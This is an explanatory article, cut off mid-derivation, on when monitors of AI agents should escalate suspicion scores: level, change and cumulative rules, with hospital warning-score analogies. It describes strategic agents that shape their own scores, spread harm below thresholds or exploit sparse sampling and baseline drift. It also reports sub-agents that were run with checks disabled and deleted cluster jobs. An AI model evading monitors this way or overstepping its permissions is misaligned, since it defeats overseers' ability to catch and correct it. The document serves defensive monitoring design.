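# When a misbehavior monitor should escalate: high suspicion, sudden rises or accumulated drift

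## Suspicion scores and the decision to escalate

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task on its own, sometimes for hours, by running commands, editing files, calling other programs and reading the results. A company with thousands of agents cannot have people read everything they do, so it uses a second model or program, called a *monitor*, to read the activity. The monitor gives each piece of activity a *suspicion score*, a number for how much it looks like misbehavior such as sabotage, credential theft or cheating on a test. Most scores are low and nobody looks at them again, but some cases need further action. An *escalation* is the step of passing a case to a more resource-intensive check or to a response, such as human review or a pause.

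A monitor can use several kinds of rule to decide when suspicion scores warrant escalation. A *level rule* escalates when a single score exceeds a threshold. A *change rule* escalates when a score rises sharply above recent scores, however high or low those were. A *cumulative rule* keeps a running total of excess suspicion and escalates when the total exceeds a threshold, even if no single score was remarkable. Statisticians first developed level rules in the 1920s and cumulative rules in the 1950s, to inspect factory output. The mathematics carries over fairly well to AI agents, though the assumptions behind it carry over less well.

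### From transcript to response

A monitor reads transcripts, which are records of an agent's sessions that include the instructions, each command or edit and its result, and often the model's written reasoning. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the usual sequence at AI companies. Monitors flag suspicious transcripts, then human reviewers judge whether the flagged activity is concerning and decide on a response. The monitoring is offline, meaning that it happens after the agent has acted, so an alarm can't prevent the act that set it off, but it can prevent the next one and limit how long a pattern goes on.

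Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in its February 2026 risk report that a supervising model checked at least 10 percent of the code edits and commands that its coding agent produced for more than 90 percent of employees. The supervisor flagged on the order of 10,000 cases a week. A smaller model then removed common kinds of false positive, a tool summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries along with about 20 full transcripts a week. In tests, the supervisor flagged 91 percent of 187 synthetic attacks, but the tests did not cover the smaller model that filtered its flags. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), puts the later number of transcripts for manual review at about 50 a week.

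OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists more layers: probes that read the agent's internal activations, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and then a human response. The same staged filtering works on old records. When Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs that its models had reached the open internet during tests, a first scan narrowed them to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed.

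The first step in a funnel like this usually works as a level rule. The supervisor flags a case or lets it pass, and later steps don't receive the scores of mildly suspicious cases that pass. A designer who wants a cumulative rule has to keep those scores.

The choice of rule also depends on how people respond to an alarm. Anthropic staff weigh several factors when deciding how much effort to spend on an odd behavior, and they are less likely to pursue failures that are rare and have no clear path to catastrophe. The company expected this follow-up to catch blatant misalignment, but not to reliably catch subtler misalignment that leaves no conclusive evidence. A cumulative alarm is likely to present the subtler kind of case, with many mildly odd sessions and none that is conclusive on its own.

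### Putting the scores on a common scale

A monitor's score of 70 on a scale from 0 to 100 doesn't necessarily mean a 70 percent chance of misbehavior. Calibration groups past cases with known outcomes by score, then replaces each score with the share of its group that involved misbehavior. If reviewers examined 200 sessions with scores between 65 and 75 and found misbehavior in four, a score of 70 would mean a chance of about 2 percent. Because real misbehavior is rare, the groups that matter most contain few bad cases, so companies resort to synthetic attacks. These can show how much more often a score of 70 occurs in an attack than in normal work, but not how common attacks are.

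Probabilities are also awkward to add up, because a one-point rise matters more at some levels than at others. Going from 50 to 51 percent changes very little, while going from 98 to 99 percent halves the remaining chance that the session was harmless. The log-odds transformation, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), corrects for this. It turns 50 percent into 0, 90 percent into 2.2 and 99 percent into 4.6. On this scale, going from 50 to 51 percent adds 0.04, and going from 98 to 99 percent adds 0.70.

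A deeper reason to use log-odds is that they suit a cumulative rule, which adds up evidence across sessions. By Bayes' theorem, independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so they add on the logarithmic scale. Each session's log-odds also includes the log of the starting odds of misbehavior, which the designer has to subtract from every session before summing, or the total will count it repeatedly. Scores of exactly 0 and 100 become infinite, so a designer caps them, perhaps at 1 and 99. The transformation also does not calibrate the scores, so if a score of 90 is wrong, the resulting log-odds of 2.2 is wrong too.

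Calibration done on one kind of session may fail on another. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, tested monitors on synthetically extended transcripts of a simulated bank-transfer task. Beyond 30,000 tokens (the word fragments in which language models read text), standard monitors gave harmless runs higher suspicion scores than malicious ones. Calibrating long and short sessions separately would remove a general rise in the scores of long sessions, but harmless runs would still score higher than malicious ones. Where harmless sessions outscore malicious ones of the same length, the monitor needs fixing, because no escalation rule will make up for the error.

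To keep the arithmetic simple, the numerical examples from here on use standardized scores. Each score, transformed or not, is measured from the mean for normal work and divided by the standard deviation for normal work. Scores from normal work then have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The examples also assume that scores are independent and follow the normal distribution, the bell curve. One harmless score in 44 then exceeds 2, one in 741 exceeds 3, and about one in 31,600 exceeds 4. Misbehavior raises the mean, and an agent whose scores average 1 is one standard deviation more suspicious than usual.

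Real scores don't follow a bell curve. Harmless ones tend to pile up near the bottom of the scale, language models tend to give round numbers, and high scores in harmless work are probably much more common than the curve implies. The 10,000 weekly flags at Anthropic came when neither the supervisors nor employees had found any action that would contribute significantly to the sabotage the company was worried about. So a designer should not plan staffing around a figure of "one in 31,600" taken from a table.

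Converting scores by rank helps with the shape of their distribution. A score higher than 97.7 percent of scores from harmless records becomes a 2, because 97.7 percent of a standard bell curve lies below 2. But the method runs out of data at the high scores that a level rule depends on. With 10,000 harmless records, the most extreme rank corresponds to about 3.7, and anything beyond that is extrapolation.

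### Three rules on one series

Here are ten successive standardized scores, with the quantities that the change rule and the cumulative rule compare with their thresholds. The thresholds are lower than a working system would use, so that ten scores are enough to trigger every rule.

| Position | Score | Rise above the mean of the previous three | Running total of excess over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
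| 1 | 0.2 | – | 0 |
| 2 | −0.9 | – | 0 |
| 3 | −1.2 | – | 0 |
| 4 | −0.7 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.1 | −0.2 | 3.1 |
| 9 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 6.7 |

A level rule with a threshold of 3 escalates at the tenth score. A change rule that requires a rise of more than 2.5 escalates at the fifth, which is not especially high but follows three low scores. The change rule does not respond to the tenth score, the highest of all, because the scores just before it had already risen. The last column shows a CUSUM, the standard cumulative rule. It subtracts an *allowance*, here 0.5, from each score, adds the result to a total that never falls below zero, and escalates when the total passes a threshold. With a threshold of 3, it escalates at the eighth score.

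Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, gives a general form that covers all of these. The alarm time is

τ = inf{*t* ≥ 1 : *W*ₜ(*Z*₁, …, *Z*ₜ) > *b*},

the first moment at which some statistic *W*, computed from the scores *Z* so far, exceeds a threshold *b*. The designer picks *b* to control false alarms in normal operation. Written this way, the rules differ only in what they do with the past. A level rule ignores it, a change rule subtracts it from the present score, and a cumulative rule adds it.

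Because of that difference, the rules catch different kinds of misbehavior. Suppose an agent commits one severe act, such as deleting a database, and the monitor scores it at 5 while the actions around it score near 0. The level rule and the change rule both escalate immediately. The CUSUM total rises by 4.5, which is enough to cross the table's threshold of 3 but not a more cautious threshold of 5.

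Now suppose the excess is small and constant: an agent does every piece of safety research slightly worse than it could, and its scores average 1 from some point on. A single score then exceeds 3 only once in 44. The change rule has a brief chance when the shift happens, and after three scores its comparison group has risen as well. The CUSUM gains 0.5 per score on average and passes 3 after about six. (The comparison flatters it somewhat, since a CUSUM with so low a threshold also gives a false alarm about once in 118 harmless scores, against once in 741 for the level rule.)

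In a slow climb, the average might rise by 0.05 with every score, as it could if an agent's shortcuts got a little bolder each time. The expected rise above the previous three scores is always 0.1, far too small for the change rule to detect. The average takes 60 scores to reach the level rule's threshold of 3, though a chance peak will probably cross it sooner. The CUSUM starts to build steadily after ten scores, when the average passes the allowance, and crosses its threshold roughly ten scores later. This holds only while the *baseline*, the set of scores that count as normal, stays fixed. If the designer keeps re-estimating it from recent data, the climb can become part of the baseline.

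### False alarms and delay

A false alarm is an escalation on a stream of scores from normal behavior. The *false-alarm interval* is the average number of scores between false alarms on such a stream, and the *detection delay* is the average number of scores between the start of misbehavior and the alarm. A designer wants a long interval and a short delay, but the same threshold controls both, so improving one worsens the other. This trade-off is easy to compute for the level rule. The delays below include the score that triggers the alarm.

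| Threshold | False-alarm interval | Delay if scores average 1 | Delay if scores average 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44 | 6.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 741 | 44 | 2 |
| 4 | 31,600 | 741 | 6.3 |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 4 makes false alarms about 43 times rarer, but it delays escalation by about four scores for flagrant misbehavior and about 700 for mild misbehavior.

The other rules have the same tradeoff between false alarms and delay, though the amount of delay differs from rule to rule. A harmless stream sometimes produces, by chance, a run of scores that looks like the start of real misbehavior, and a rule that uses only the scores can't distinguish the two. To ignore more of these chance runs, the rule must require more evidence before it escalates. That delays its response to real misbehavior, because misbehavior of a given severity produces evidence at a limited rate.

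False alarms matter because they use up the *audit budget*, the number of cases that reviewers can examine in a given time. If a company's agents produce 100,000 scores a week, a level rule with a threshold of 3 yields about 135 false alarms a week. A team that reads 20 transcripts a week would need a false-alarm interval of 5,000 scores just to keep up with the false alarms, and would have no time left to review true ones.

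Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, measured how well current models handle this trade-off. They had several models review agent transcripts that people had already labeled for misbehavior. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, the strongest model caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating to get a better score on a task) and around 80 percent of the sandbagging (hiding an ability). But that rate means one false alarm for every 20 harmless transcripts, a false-alarm interval of 20, so 400 harmless transcripts would fill all 20 places in the weekly reading. Hall and Thompson concluded that AI auditors look extremely useful for estimating how common misbehavior is, but do not look feasible where it is very important to catch nearly every case.

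GovAI asks companies to report the time between an attack and its detection, which includes the wait for a reviewer. Measuring delay by the number of scores before an alarm leaves out that wait. When alarms come in faster than people can read them, a queue forms, so a lower threshold can raise the alarm after fewer scores but increase the total time to detection.

### What counts as one stream

Every rule so far applies to a *stream*, the time-ordered scores of one monitored thing. Someone has to decide what a stream covers before choosing a threshold. It could cover the steps within one session, the successive sessions of one agent or account, or all the traffic of one model version.

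The choice matters most for weak evidence. Suppose an agent runs 25 sessions, and each scores 0.6 standard deviations above the harmless average. No single session is unusual, since 27 percent of harmless sessions score higher. But the scores sum to 15, while the sum of 25 harmless scores has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. The agent's total is therefore three standard deviations above the mean, which happens by chance once in 741 times. In general, an average excess of *e* over *n* sessions puts the total *e*√*n* standard deviations above the mean. A monitor can compute this total only if something links the sessions, such as an agent's identity, an account, a credential or a shared task. A cumulative rule that restarts from zero with each session can't add scores across sessions, however low its threshold.

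A monitor can link sessions only if they are retained. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives this as the reason for a 30-day retention period on the company's most capable models. The most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so analyzing each interaction separately and then discarding it is not enough. Anthropic's policy page for those models also says that some misuse becomes detectable only across many requests. The Stack, a trade publication, reported that an Anthropic staff member said OpenAI had come to the same conclusion, because unusual activity is much easier to detect over hours or days. These statements are not neutral evidence, since both companies sell the models in question and had customers to persuade. The √*n* arithmetic does not depend on their statements, however, and according to the commentary in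 *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company has caught several real attacks from compromised accounts only by looking across many requests over time.

A drawback of wider streams is that they dilute the signal from any one session. If a model version runs 1,000 sessions a day, their average score has a standard deviation of about 0.03. One session with a score of 5 moves that average by 0.005, which nobody will notice. But an update that raises every session's score by 0.1 moves the average by more than three standard deviations, even though no single session looks odd. An alarm on a model-version stream therefore reflects the model and doesn't identify a particular transcript, so reviewers have to draw a sample and look for what changed. Because streams of different widths pick up different problems, it is reasonable to run a rule on more than one of them, provided the audit budget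 covers the combined false alarms.

Sampling also leaves gaps in the stream of scores. The commentary on Anthropic's August report lists sampling rates of 100 percent for some agent traffic, 25 percent for impactful tool calls by common coding agents, and as low as 0.2 percent for other internal traffic with signs of tool use. At 0.2 percent, an agent that makes 1,000 calls produces two scores on average, which show little about how suspicion changes over time. According to the commentary, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating all happened on the traffic sampled at 0.2 percent.

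Sub-agents, which an agent starts to do part of its work, raise a related problem. The commentary retells an incident in which an employee's agent started sub-agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. The monitoring covered neither the main agent nor the sub-agents, and Anthropic found out from the missing jobs. A designer who defines a stream as "one agent" has to specify whether it includes that agent's sub-agents and, if so, make sure that their scores are added to it.

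### Scores that depend on one another

Independence is the assumption behind the standardized scale most likely to mislead a designer, because it fails even when each score is well calibrated on its own. Xie argues that a deployed language model is better described as a dependent process than as a series of separate answers. Each completed interaction consists of a prompt, a response and any feedback that follows. The next prompt and response may each depend on everything that came before. An analyst computes a score from each interaction, using a formula that may also depend on the history.

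The scores in a session thus depend on each other for two reasons, the agent's behavior and the way the monitor scores it. The supervisor in Anthropic's February report is an example of the second, because it analyzes each new action together with all the earlier ones in the session. One strange command early on can therefore raise every later score, and a cumulative rule would then count that command many times.

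Correlation between scores makes a high total much more likely to arise by chance. In the example of the agent with 25 sessions and a total of 15, suppose each score has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before it, and the correlation halves with each further session between scores. The standard deviation of a harmless agent's total then grows from 5 to about 8.4. A total of 15 is now only 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, and chance alone produces one that high about once in 27 times, compared with once in 741 if the scores were independent. Correlation affects the level rule less, since its false alarms are as frequent as before, but they come in clusters.

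Xie handles dependence between scores by defining normal behavior as the distribution of the next score given the past. A designer can predict each score from the previous ones and accumulate only the prediction errors. These errors are close to independent, but the prediction also absorbs part of any steady excess. With a correlation of 0.5 between consecutive scores, a lasting excess of 1 standard deviation shrinks to about 0.58 standard deviations in the errors. Alternatively, the designer can keep the original scores and set the threshold by running the rule over recorded harmless streams, whole and in their original order. Shuffling the records first would destroy the dependence and make the interval between false alarms look longer than it is.

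## Escalating on a high score or on a sudden rise

### The level rule as a control chart

A level rule works like the upper limit on a control chart, which Walter Shewhart devised in 1924 for the Bell telephone system. Bell buried much of its equipment underground, where repairs were expensive, and its engineers wanted to know when a change in factory output was more than ordinary variation. A Shewhart chart plots a measurement over time, with a line at the normal mean and limits three standard deviations above and below it. When a point falls outside the limits, staff look for a cause. A factory needs both limits because a part can be too thick or too thin, but a monitor needs only the upper one because unusually low suspicion is not a reason to escalate.

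Suppose misbehavior raises the mean standardized score by δ. The chance that a score exceeds 3 is then 1 − Φ(3 − δ), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. If the scores are independent, the average delay is 1 divided by that chance. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, lists averages for the two-sided chart of one false alarm every 370 scores and delays of 155, 44 and 2 scores for lasting shifts of 0.5, 1 and 3. Dropping the lower limit doubles the false-alarm interval to 741 scores and barely changes the delays, with the longest rising from 155 to 161.

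Individual delays vary widely around these averages. With a shift of 1, the rule escalates half of the agents within 31 scores, but only nine in ten within 100.

All these figures assume a bell curve, but real suspicion scores have a longer upper tail. SigmaXL's *Shewhart ARL*, a guide to a statistics program, calculates that when scores follow an exponential distribution, in which most values are low and a few are very high, the two-sided chart gives a false alarm every 55 scores instead of every 370. Exponential scores never fall more than one standard deviation below their mean, so all those false alarms come from the upper limit. A monitor with only an upper limit would therefore also give a false alarm every 55 scores, instead of every 741 as its designer expected.

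The designer can restore the interval of 741 by raising the threshold from 3 to 5.6, but the delays get much longer:

| Lasting shift | Average delay with bell-curve scores, threshold 3 | Average delay with exponential scores, threshold 5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 161 | 449 |
| 1 | 44 | 273 |
| 3 | 2 | 37 |

The table assumes that misbehavior adds the same amount to every score. Converting the skewed scores to a bell curve by rank would not shorten the delays in the last column. A level rule escalates the same cases after any conversion that preserves the order of the scores, as long as the threshold is converted too. To shorten the delays, the designer needs a monitor that gives fewer high scores to harmless work, or a rule that uses more than one score at a time.

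A monitor can average its scores in groups. The average of four independent scores has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the limit falls from 3 to 1.5. Detecting a shift of 1 then takes about 6.3 averages, or 25 scores instead of 44. Flagrant misbehavior takes longer to detect, because each average needs four scores. Averaging can also hide a single severe act. One score of 5 and three scores of 0 average 1.25, which is below the limit. Averaging the step scores across a whole session carries the same risk.

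Factories have also long used extra tests for suspicious runs, such as two out of three successive points beyond two standard deviations. In SigmaXL's simulation, adding seven such tests to the two-sided chart cut the delay in detecting a shift of 1 from 44 scores to about 10, but false alarms came about every 89 scores instead of every 370. Some of that speed comes from accepting more false alarms, since a plain chart with limits low enough to give a false alarm every 89 scores would have a delay of about 16. The rest comes from looking at recent scores together, though a CUSUM gets a similar delay with a false alarm only every 465 scores.

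### The noise in a difference

The simplest change rule subtracts the previous score from the current one and escalates when the difference exceeds a threshold. Subtraction removes anything that raised both scores equally. For example, if an agent does security testing all day, the monitor may score all of its work fairly high, but the difference between consecutive scores is still around zero.

The cost is that a difference contains the random variation of two scores. Let each score have variance σ², and let *r* be the correlation between successive scores. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which is *r*σ²:

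Var(*Z*ₜ − *Z*ₜ₋₁) = σ² + σ² − 2*r*σ² = 2(1 − *r*)σ².

If successive scores are independent, their correlation *r* is 0 and their difference has twice the variance of a single score. The standard deviation is then √2 times as large, so a change rule needs a threshold of 4.24 to give false alarms as rarely as a level rule with a threshold of 3. The difference is as noisy as a single score when *r* is 0.5, and less noisy only when *r* is higher.

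Successive scores can be correlated for two reasons. Scores within a stream may depend on one another, for example because the monitor rereads the earlier steps each time. Agents may also have different normal levels, so a high score from one agent tends to be followed by another from the same agent. Suppose agents' levels vary with standard deviation *b*, and each agent's scores vary independently around its own level with standard deviation *w*. The correlation between successive scores across all agents is then *b*²/(*b*² + *w*²). It exceeds one half when *b* is larger than *w*, which means that levels vary more between agents than scores vary within each agent.

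Medical laboratories use a similar rule for blood tests, called a *delta check*. It compares a patient's result with the previous one and holds the new result for review if the difference is too large. *Post-analytical laboratory work*, a set of Croatian national recommendations, gives the limit as √2 × *Z* × √(CV_A² + CV_I²), where CV_A is the imprecision of the test, CV_I is the normal variation within one patient, and *Z* is the number of standard deviations for the chosen confidence level. The factor of √2 appears here, as it does for independent scores, because the formula treats the two results as independent fluctuations around the patient's own level.

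The recommendations also use the *index of individuality* to identify when a general reference range works poorly. The index is roughly the variation within one person divided by the variation between people, although *Current and emerging concepts in biological and analytical variation* warns that some authors invert the ratio. When the index is below 1.4, and especially below 0.6, a result can lie inside the general range and still be a significant change for that patient. In the notation above, the index is *w*/*b*, so 1.4 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34 and 0.6 to about 0.74. The break-even correlation of one half corresponds to an index of 1. A later Croatian document, *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics*, accordingly advises delta checks only for tests that doctors order often and that have a low index.

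A designer can compute the same ratio from recorded harmless streams before choosing between a level rule and a change rule. The calculation takes an afternoon and largely settles which rule to use for agents that are not trying to avoid the monitor.

The choice between percentages and log-odds matters more for a change rule than for a level rule. A change rule on percentages treats a rise from 40% to 60% the same as a rise from 75% to 95%. In log-odds, these rises are 0.8 and 1.8, so a change rule might escalate only the second.

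### Two worked cases

In the first example, a company's agents all have the same normal level of 0, and their scores are independent with a standard deviation of 1. One agent starts to misbehave, and its average score jumps to 3 and stays there. The designer has set each rule to raise a false alarm on one harmless score in 741, so the threshold is 3 for the level rule and 4.24 for the change rule.

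The level rule now has a 50 percent chance of escalating at each score and a 97 percent chance of escalating within five scores. For the change rule, the first difference after the jump averages 3 with a standard deviation of 1.41, so its chance of exceeding 4.24 is 1 − Φ((4.24 − 3)/1.41), or about 19 percent. Each later difference is between two raised scores, so the average returns to 0 and the chance of an alarm falls back to 1 in 741, the same as for a harmless agent, even if the misbehavior continues at full strength for a month.

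Now suppose the agents have different jobs, and their normal levels vary with a standard deviation of 3. Each agent's scores still vary around its own level with a standard deviation of 1. One agent's scores jump by 6.

The change rule works as before, because the agent's normal level cancels out of the difference. At the jump, the difference averages 6 and exceeds 4.24 about 89 percent of the time. A common level threshold has to allow for variation between agents as well as within each agent's scores. Scores across the whole company have a standard deviation of √(9 + 1), or 3.16, so a false-alarm rate of 1 in 741 needs a threshold of 9.5. A randomly chosen agent's first score after the jump exceeds that threshold only about 14 percent of the time.

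The 14 percent figure overstates how well the threshold works for a typical agent, because it comes almost entirely from agents whose scores were already high before the jump. An agent with the average normal level of 0 rises to 6, and then only about one in 4,000 of its scores exceeds 9.5. Over the first ten scores after the jump, the chance of catching a randomly chosen agent rises only to about 26 percent, since agents that started low stay well below the threshold. False alarms also come mostly from agents with high normal levels. A harmless agent whose normal level is 9 exceeds the threshold on nearly a third of its scores, and reviewers who keep finding nothing wrong with it will presumably start to skip it.

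### Subtracting an agent's own mean

The change rule does better in the second case because it removes differences between agents. It does worse in the first because the previous score is a poor estimate of an agent's normal level: it is noisy, and one step after the jump it is already elevated. A long-run average of the agent's harmless scores avoids both problems. The designer subtracts this average from each new score and applies an ordinary level threshold to the difference.

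If the average comes from *n* independent past scores, the remainder has a variance of 1 + 1/*n*. With *n* = 1 this is the successive difference, with its variance of 2. With *n* = 25 the standard deviation is 1.02, hardly more than that of a single score around a perfectly known mean. With the mean known, the chances of escalation in the two cases are:

| Rule | Same normal level, jump of 3 | Normal levels vary, jump of 6 |
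|---|---|---|
| Common level threshold | 50% at every score | 14% at the first score |
| Difference from the previous score | 19%, once | 89%, once |
| Difference from the agent's own long-run mean | 50% at every score | 99.9% at every score |

Most of the benefit that people expect from a change rule comes from comparing each agent with its own baseline, which a designer can do without the change rule's short memory. The baseline requires enough harmless history. A new agent has no history, and if an agent has misbehaved since its first day, its baseline already includes the misbehavior.

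Many working systems fall in between and compare the average of a short recent window with that of a longer window before it. If the short window holds *s* independent scores and the long one holds *l*, the difference between their averages has a variance of 1/*s* + 1/*l*. With 5 and 50 scores, the standard deviation is 0.47, so a threshold of three standard deviations is 1.41. Suppose an agent's average score rises by 2 and stays there. When the short window has filled with raised scores, the rule has about a 90 percent chance of escalating at that moment, while a level rule with a threshold of 3 has only a 58 percent chance of escalating at any point during those five scores. The long window then starts to fill with raised scores too, so the expected difference drops below the threshold about 20 scores after the rise and reaches zero after 55. A longer window delays the point at which the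 rule absorbs the shift but does not prevent it.

A monitor can also subtract only part of the previous score. If scores have variance 1, *Z*ₜ − *rZ*ₜ₋₁ has variance 1 − *r*², which is never more than the variance of the plain score or of the full difference. At a correlation of one half, where full differencing leaves the variance unchanged, partial subtraction reduces it by a quarter. It also preserves half of a lasting rise, while full differencing removes all of it.

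Subtracting each agent's mean still assumes that all agents' scores are equally variable. *Models to estimate biological variation components and interpretation of serial results* points out that the delta-check limit used in laboratories also treats every patient as having the same internal variation. If one agent's scores have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, they exceed its own mean by 3 once in 15 times, and an alarm meant to be rare goes off most days. Dividing by each agent's own standard deviation after subtracting its mean fixes this, but estimating a standard deviation well takes more history.

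### Level and trend on hospital wards

No published comparison of these rules on AI agents is nearly as large as those on hospital patients. Nurses measure heart rate, breathing, blood pressure, temperature and blood oxygen every few hours, and the hospital must decide when the readings justify calling a doctor. Most warning scores use only the latest readings, so they are level rules.

*The value of vital sign trends for detecting clinical deterioration on the wards* (Churpek, Adhikari and Edelson, 2016) tested whether adding earlier readings to the current ones improves predictions. The study used 269,999 admissions to five hospitals, of which 16,452 ended in a cardiac arrest, a transfer to intensive care or a death on the ward. Its models were built on 60 percent of the data and tested on the other 40 percent. Each model predicted whether a patient would deteriorate within four hours,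 using either the current readings alone or the current readings plus one summary of the earlier ones. The summaries included the change from the previous reading, the slope over six readings, and the highest and lowest values so far.

The AUC measures accuracy as the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case that ends in deterioration than to one that does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Adding trends raised the AUC from 0.74 to 0.78. The slope was the most useful summary, raising the AUC by 0.013 for an average vital sign. Adding the change from the previous reading lowered it by 0.002.

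Brekke, Puntervoll and colleagues (2019), in *The value of vital sign trends in predicting and monitoring clinical deterioration*, report some of the results for separate vital signs:

| Vital sign | Current value alone | Plus change from previous value | Plus best summary of earlier values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.66 (slope) |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.64 (slope) |
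| Oxygen saturation | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 (minimum) |

This is unsurprising given the noise in the readings. If a reading climbs steadily and the errors are independent, a slope fitted to six readings has about six times the signal-to-noise ratio of the difference between the last two. The minimum and maximum record how bad the patient has been, not how suddenly the patient changed, so adding them to a level rule makes it take earlier readings into account.

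Brekke and colleagues call these gains minor. Their systematic review screened 7,366 references and found only two eligible studies, both observational, and they rated the certainty of the evidence as low. Treatment also makes the comparison harder to interpret, because staff may have acted on some of the high readings and prevented the predicted outcome.

Later results are mostly similar. Forster, McKeever and colleagues, in *Predicting Outcome in Acute Respiratory Admissions*, studied NEWS2, the British warning score that adds up points for how far each vital sign is from normal and calls for urgent review at 5. They added the highest score of the preceding 24 hours to the current one. The AUC for death within a day rose from 0.888 to 0.902, and from 0.880 to 0.898 in a later group of patients, where the combined score would have triggered 9.2 percent fewer escalations without missing more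 deaths. The 24-hour maximum improved the model most, but every other summary of past scores they tried also helped at least a little. That included the change from the previous score, so the slight harm that Churpek and colleagues found from that measure may not be general.

Gonem, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration*, got a larger improvement, from 0.857 to 0.906, using 31,590 admissions. At about the same sensitivity of 74 percent, false alarms fell from 16.5 to 11.1 percent of all sets of readings. Their model combined trends with finer measurements of the current state, so it is unclear from the study how much of the improvement came from the trends. In the model for deterioration that needed urgent treatment, a high heart rate raised the predicted risk, but a high recent average heart rate lowered it. The fitted model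 therefore partly subtracted each patient's own baseline, although nobody had designed it to, and a fast pulse counted for less in a patient whose pulse was usually fast.

Two studies of the original NEWS score suggest that a rule that escalates only when the score rises would miss many patients who need intensive care. *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* (Torvik, Nymo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 264 such transfers at a Norwegian hospital. In the 24 hours before transfer, 62 percent of the patients had scored 5 or more. For 169 of the transfers, the records allowed a comparison with the previous two days. The highest score had stayed flat or fallen in 53 percent of these, and only 16 percent had newly crossed the threshold of 5. A new crossing was also weak evidence that a patient would need a transfer, since across the wards as a whole only about 2 percent of patient-days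 with a crossing would lead to one.

*Trends in the national early warning score are associated with subsequent mortality* (Loisa, Kallonen et al., 2022) followed 11,331 patients in Finland over their first three days on a ward. Among those who died on days 4 to 7, the median daily score rose from 5 to 6, while among survivors it fell from 1.5 to 1. The gap between the groups was 3.5 points on the first day, and the trends widened it by only 1.5. Someone who could see either a patient's score or its trend, but not both, would do better with the score.

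### From patients to agents that may act strategically

The variance formulas apply directly to AI agents, because they describe harmless scores and don't depend on what a misbehaving agent wants. The hospital AUCs apply much less well, because they depend on how illness develops, and a patient's blood pressure falls regardless of what the patient wants. An agent that knows about its monitor can choose how it misbehaves, and may be able to influence its scores that way. In that case, the share of past incidents that began with a sudden rise is a weak guide to how the next one will begin.

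Against such an agent, a level rule with a fixed threshold caps the score that any single action can have without escalation, whatever came before it. A change rule limits only the size of each rise, so on its own it doesn't limit the scores the agent can eventually reach or the harm it can do. Running a fixed level threshold alongside any change rule counters this. The agent can still spread harm over many actions that each score below the threshold, which a cumulative rule and the worst-case bounds discussed later address.

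Individual means also need protection, because a strategic agent has some control over the standard it is judged by if its own recent behavior sets its normal level. A designer can take the mean from sessions that reviewers have checked, or from other agents doing the same kind of work, and can cap how far any agent's mean may lie above the company average. The cap also fixes the highest score that can avoid escalation. With a cap of 2 and a threshold of 3, every score above 5 is escalated. The cap causes some extra false alarms on harmless agents whose normal level is above it.

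The best reason to keep a change rule is that many sudden rises have nothing to do with a strategic agent. An attacker may take over an account, an update may alter the model, or an agent may read a web page with hidden instructions and start to follow them. Delta checks began in the 1970s for a similar purpose, to notice when a laboratory had mixed up two patients' samples. *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks* reports that they are now poor evidence of a mix-up, because barcodes and automation have made mix-ups rare and most large changes come from the patient's condition. Change alarms on agents will probably become weaker evidence in the same way, because as companies get better at preventing account takeovers, a larger share of the remaining alarms will come from ordinary changes of task, such as when an agent finishes writing documentation and starts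 testing a firewall. Comparing each score with others from the same kind of task removes many of these alarms.

When the scores of many agents jump at once, the most likely cause is something they share. *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* (Yilmaz, Sen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to laboratory equipment. If results from one patient after another exceed the limit for change, the analyzer may be at fault. For a company with thousands of agents, a simultaneous rise would suggest a new version of the monitor, or of the model that the agents run on. A reviewer should check for that before opening individual transcripts, because the check uses one place in the audit budget instead of several hundred.

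## Escalating on small excesses that add up

A level rule with a threshold of 3 takes 161 scores on average to catch an agent whose scores average half a standard deviation above normal, because it ignores every score below the threshold. A cumulative rule uses those scores. The standard one is CUSUM, which the Cambridge statistician Ewan Page published in 1954.

### From the likelihood ratio to a running total

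The likelihood ratio of a score *x* is the probability density of *x* under misbehavior divided by its density in normal work. Suppose normal scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and misbehavior moves the mean to δ. Most of the two formulas then cancels, and the logarithm of the ratio is

log(*f*₁(*x*)/*f*₀(*x*)) = δ*x* − δ²/2 = δ(*x* − δ/2).

A score is evidence of misbehavior if it is above δ/2 and of normal work if it is below. If the scores are independent, their log-likelihood ratios can be summed to give the total evidence.

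Abraham Wald built a test on this sum in the 1940s. The tester adds the log-likelihood ratios until the total reaches an upper limit, which means "misbehaving", or a lower limit, which means "normal". *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* (Maghsoodloo, 2013) gives the limits as log((1 − β)/α) and log(β/(1 − α)), where α is the chance of a false alarm and β is the chance of a miss. With α at 1 percent and β at 10 percent, the limits are 4.5 and −2.3.

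A monitor can't stop at "normal", because an agent that is harmless today may misbehave tomorrow. Page's rule handles this by starting a new test whenever the total falls to zero. Dividing everything by δ gives the usual form:

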